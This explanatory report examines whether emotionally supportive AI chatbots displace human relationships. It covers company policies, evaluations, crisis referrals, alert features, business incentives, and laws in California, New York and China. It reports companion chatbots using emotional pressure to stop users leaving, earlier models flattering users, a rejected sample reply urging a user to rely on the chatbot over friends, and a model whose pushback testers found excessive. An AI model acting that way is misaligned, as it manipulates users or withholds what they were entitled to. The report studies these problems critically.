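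*Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Shaphali Gupta and colleagues that seem to show a larger effect. In the first, 167 students imagined feeling lonely and talking to a chatbot. Those who imagined an emotionally intelligent one expected to feel better but less connected to other people. The headline overstates this, since nobody in the experiments talked to a chatbot or lost a friend. Kirk's trial is better evidence because its participants did talk to one.

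### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, has a section on users' ties to the real world that forbids any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". This comes close to banning substitution, because it covers a chatbot that leaves someone out of practice at listening or less interested in company. OpenAI gives the rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build products on its models can switch it off. The company acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

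OpenAI's rule allows users to form a bond with the chatbot. In one sample conversation, a user admits to romantic feelings for it, and the approved reply is that this is fine if it doesn't harm real relationships or make the user withdraw. In another, a user wants to stop talking to friends who never understand them. The approved reply warns that this could make the user lonelier and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel. In the rejected reply, the chatbot agrees that people let you down and invites the user to rely on it.

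Anthropic relies more on judgement than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having "other beneficial sources of support". Redirection isn't meant to be automatic. According to the constitution, if Claude were trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs, and carry that attitude into other situations.

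OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the most detailed published tests of such a policy. The company wrote more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in which users showed signs of emotional reliance, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships. An updated GPT-5 gave the response OpenAI wanted in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the version from two months earlier. Clinicians counted 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but it now routinely tests new ones for emotional reliance.

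The 97% comes from OpenAI's own automated grader, and pairs of clinicians judging the same question reached the same verdict on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time. More importantly, the tests cover what the model writes, not what the user does next. In one of OpenAI's sample replies, the chatbot tells a user who prefers AI to people that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". The chatbot has no way to check whether that is true. The reply ends by asking what makes talking to the chatbot feel easier, which continues the conversation without naming anyone the user could call.

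OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million at the time, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. But people without this attachment can also stop confiding in friends because they find ChatGPT more convenient, and the tests don't cover that.

A chatbot that challenges its users also risks annoying them. Anthropic took old conversations in which earlier models may have flattered people and had its late-2025 models continue them. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, corrected course in 37% of cases, and the largest, Opus 4.5, in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more. Testers sometimes found this excessive, and Anthropic toned it down in Opus. More than half of Ibrahim's participants most wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, so a company whose chatbot pushes back more than its rivals' may lose users.

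### Referring people to other help

On Claude's website, a small AI model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it detects them, a banner appears with ways to chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find services in the user's country. In Anthropic's tests, its late-2025 models responded appropriately to at least 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk. In longer test conversations, two of those models responded appropriately 78% and 86% of the time, up from 56% for an older model. The longer test is more relevant to confiding, because people often approach these subjects gradually.

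These results don't measure whether anyone rings the number. Helpline research suggests many won't, since few callers went on to a new service even after a trained counsellor referred them, and a link on a screen is probably less persuasive than a counsellor.

A warm hand-off, in which the first helper stays until the second has taken over, might work better. A nurse does this by walking a patient to the doctor and introducing them. A chatbot could open a chat with a crisis worker in the same window and, if the user agreed, pass on a short summary so they didn't have to repeat their story. This could also fail if the crisis worker took twenty minutes to answer, so a company that sends more people to helplines should perhaps help pay for them.

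A chatbot can alert someone the user already knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that builds on the alerts parents could already receive about teenagers.

1. The user names one adult, who must accept within a week.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
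3. Trained staff review the case, usually, the company hopes, within an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message that self-harm has come up and a request to check in. It includes no details of the chat.

The second step is the most promising for human contact because the user may make the call themselves. OpenAI justifies the feature with research showing that social connection protects against suicide, but the announcement includes no trial of the alerts. It would be useful to know how often contacts check in and whether users feel glad or betrayed. Only talk of self-harm triggers an alert, so the feature does nothing for someone who is merely becoming isolated.

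### Breaks, caps and age limits

ChatGPT may suggest a break after long use, and several laws now require reminders every two or three hours. These reminders would miss most confiding, since nobody in the month-long trial by Fang's team averaged even half an hour a day. A woman who tells a chatbot about her marriage for ten minutes every night would never see a reminder, even if she had stopped confiding in her sister.

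Many reminders also state that the chatbot isn't human, which nearly all users know. People can find it easier to open up when they believe no person is there, so the reminder may encourage some users to keep confiding.

Session caps are a stronger measure. In Zhao's experiment, two weeks without AI led people to see slightly more of each other, but the participants gave up every assistant and had all agreed to do so. A person who reaches the limit on one companion app can open another, as users of Soulmate did when it closed. A cap can also end a conversation at the worst moment. OpenAI tells its models never to quit a conversation about mental health, which is hard to combine with a strict time limit.

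Instead of capping use, companies could limit what the chatbot does to draw people back or keep them from leaving. Someone who wants to talk loses nothing if the app never messages them to say that a character misses them and doesn't argue when they leave. These limits would also be easier to justify than a cap, because they don't override anyone's choice.

Age limits are the strictest measure. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults and closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI admits teenagers, and announced separate principles for those aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Nobody has reported whether shutting teenagers out of a chatbot leads them to talk more to friends or parents. Some can also evade the limit by giving a false age, as with Character.AI's ban.

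### Helping people talk to each other

The most encouraging accounts come from people who used AI to rehearse conversations with others. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle someone in their lives. They typically had the AI analyse the situation, then asked for ideas or practised what to say. One woman had lost all her money to a scam, and her parents seemed to blame her. The AI suggested that they were worried, not angry. She explained her feelings to them, they were understanding, and she has been more willing to share things with them since, so in her case AI complemented human confidants.

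About half of the participants thought AI had improved their relationships, and these people tended to use it less over time. Some had learned to manage without it, while others were wary of depending on it. Most of those who noticed little effect kept using it. The interviews can't show how common such improvements are, because Wan and Hwang recruited people who already used AI this way and heard only their side. A charitable reading of someone's motives may also be wrong. A few participants thought the AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems, and it could be dangerous for someone whose partner mistreats them.

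Having AI draft a message is riskier than using it to rehearse one. Wan and Hwang cite an experiment in which people who used AI to write or alter what they said to someone close seemed to be making less effort. Their own participants mostly wanted ideas from AI, not wording, which they found machine-like. People who asked AI for advice often seemed to be making more effort. One woman nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her, because it showed how hard her mother was trying.

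A chatbot can also join a conversation between people. OpenAI added group chats to ChatGPT in November 2025, in which up to 20 people can talk to each other and to the chatbot. Friends planning a holiday may talk more, or each may address the chatbot and ignore the others. In other group chats, the user is the only person. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Dyads to Groups*, mention Duxiang, a Chinese app where users post their thoughts and several AI characters reply as friends would. In their three experiments, people rated support from a group of AI agents as more effective than support from one, because they felt more connected to the system. This design imitates the support of a circle of friends, so it seems more likely to replace one.

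An assistant could introduce two users who have the same trouble and want to talk. In the trial by Li's team, texting a fellow student eased loneliness, which supports this idea. But the university had vouched for those students, and they had met in person first. A company that matched strangers would have to keep out predators and scammers, and would share the blame when it failed.

Finally, AI can coach the listener. In a 2023 trial, Ashish Sharma and colleagues had 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online peer support service, write replies to people in distress. Half received suggestions from an AI system as they wrote. By an automated measure, this group's replies showed 19.6% more empathy, and 38.9% more among volunteers who found giving support difficult. For safety, the replies did not go to real people in distress, so the trial didn't show that anyone felt better. The later experiment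 with 968 adults found that coaching helps ordinary people too. Coaching can also benefit people who never use a chatbot by giving them better listeners.

### What a company loses when a user leaves

Wan and Hwang's finding that the people AI helped most used it less would worry a company that earns money from use. If a subscriber has the same chance of cancelling every month, the average revenue is

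$$\text{revenue per subscriber} = \frac{\text{monthly price}}{\text{monthly cancellation rate}}$$

Suppose a companion app charges $10 a month and 5% of its subscribers cancel each month, so the average subscriber pays $200 in total. If a redesign that encourages people to call their friends raises the cancellation rate to 6%, that total falls by a sixth, to about $167. The additional subscribers who cancel may be the ones the redesign helped most.

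Some companion apps instead pressure users to keep chatting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues analysed 1,200 real goodbyes on six apps. In 37% of them, the chatbot responded with emotional pressure, for example by hinting at something the user would miss or acting as though they could not leave. One of the six apps, Flourish, never did this. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They were also more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, which a company would miss if it judged the tactic only by the length of the conversation.

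The conflict is weaker for general-purpose assistants. People use them mostly for things other than confiding, and someone who confides in his brother will still want help with spreadsheets. Shorter chats also cost less to run. But advertising rewards longer ones, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. That March, it said it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI decides which time counts as beneficial. Anthropic has warned that business incentives could lead AI to exploit people's emotions for engagement or revenue.

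### Measuring contact with people

A company that wanted to know whether its chatbot replaces people would have to measure contact with people. After trying a new design on a random half of a group of users, it could ask everyone, "In the past week, how many people did you talk to about something that matters to you?" By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each half to detect an effect of *d* standard deviations is

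$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take 6,400 people in each half of the trial, or 12,800 altogether. Even if only 1% of the people invited answered, the company would need to invite about 1.3 million, less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025. A trial this size would be routine for a large AI company, though university researchers can rarely manage one.

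The test should run for months, and the company should report results for heavy users separately. Counting conversations is not enough, because if managers' bonuses depended on the count, the chatbot might nag people into calls that neither side wanted. Asking people how lonely they feel and whether the conversations went well would guard against that.

### The rules in California, New York and China

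California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and publish their procedures for doing so. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours of continuous use. They must also take steps to keep sexual material from minors. Operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, but that number won't measure how many users followed a referral.

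The July 2025 draft of the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) came closer to targeting substitution than the final version. It would have required reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally, and regular break reminders for adults as well as minors. Legislators removed the first requirement and limited the break reminders to minors. The final version does not forbid a companion app from pleading with an adult not to leave, though other laws may.

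New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to have a way of detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell all users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start and at least every three hours of continued use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Nothing in the law concerns users' friends or families.

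China's rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026, prohibit providers from designing services to replace real social interaction or induce addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers also must not damage users' real relationships by pandering to users or making them emotionally dependent. They must let users leave without trying to keep them talking, which would rule out the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied. Users who show signs of dependence must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user's life is in danger, the provider must contact their guardian or emergency contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

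The media researcher 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared an earlier draft of these rules with the two American laws. According to 辛, American legislators treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide what kind of relationship they want with it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's regulators assume that users are vulnerable and try to protect their social ties.

The ban on replacing social interaction will be hard to enforce because a regulator would have to know what users would have done without the service. Providers must submit safety assessments that cover usage time and users' ages, among other things, but Latham & Watkins list nothing about contact with other people. The largest fine is about $30,000, which is what 150 subscribers would pay in the invented example above, though the authorities can also order a service to stop.

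The rules may also not cover most confiding. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, noted that much would depend on whether it covered only companion chatbots or nearly all chatbots. The final version covers services that imitate a person and provide ongoing emotional interaction, and excludes question-answering services and work assistants. Someone who tells a work assistant about a divorce may therefore get none of these protections.

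### Objections to redirection

One objection is that redirecting users to other people is paternalistic. An adult may have good reasons to tell a chatbot something and not a cousin, and the company knows far less about the cousin than the user does. This is a strong argument against caps and forced breaks, but a weaker one against a question such as "Does anyone else know?", which users can ignore. A chatbot could also ask once whether the user wants such questions and remember the answer. Leaving out redirection is rarely neutral, since a chatbot that promises never to cancel on its users is steering them too. Users' preferences don't settle the matter either, because a month of personal chats can move those preferences towards AI. What someone wants after a year may partly be a result of the design.

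People can also feel redirection as rejection. Someone who finally describes an assault and receives a telephone number in reply may conclude that even a machine doesn't want to hear about it. OpenAI counts it as a failure when a chatbot answers a suicidal user by saying it isn't a therapist and moving straight to a hotline. In Shi's experiments, people who wanted to talk to an AI and got a human stranger were less satisfied, so a push at the wrong moment might make someone less willing to turn to people. In less urgent cases, a chatbot can avoid much of this by listening tonight and suggesting a call for tomorrow.

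Some users have nobody to confide in, and "talk to a friend" would remind them of it. Others would be in danger if they confided in the people around them. A chatbot therefore has to ask whether the user has someone safe to talk to before it suggests anyone. If not, it needs something else to offer, such as a befriending service or a nearby club. For a housebound man who has already tried these, it should stop suggesting them and keep him company.

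Alerts raise the hardest problem, which is privacy. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a million people enrolled and the same rate applied, 1,500 of them would have such conversations in a given week. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else would produce 1,350 correct warnings and nearly 5,000 false ones. Human reviewers can remove many of the false warnings before they reach a family member, but this requires strangers at the company to read some of the most private things people have written.

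Fear of an alert may also stop people from confiding in AI, since some do so because nobody will act on what they say. China requires providers to contact someone when a life is at risk, so users there who want to avoid an alert must keep quiet or find another service. OpenAI's system is optional, which lowers that risk, but it can alert only people the user named before the crisis began.
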